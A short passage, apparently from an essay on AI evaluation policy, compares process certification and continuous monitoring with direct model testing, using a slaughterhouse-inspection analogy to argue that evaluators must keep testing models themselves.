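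OpenAI's proposal would set thresholds for when a new version needs another evaluation. Nguyen and colleagues would certify a company's processes and continuous monitoring, and would call early evaluations provisional. Monitoring can catch changes that a single test misses, at least where the developer still controls the model. But a company can follow a good process and still produce a dangerous model, just as a slaughterhouse could have sensible rules and still leave spinal cord on the carcass. Inspectors found the spinal cord by looking at carcasses, and evaluators will likewise have to keep testing the models themselves.
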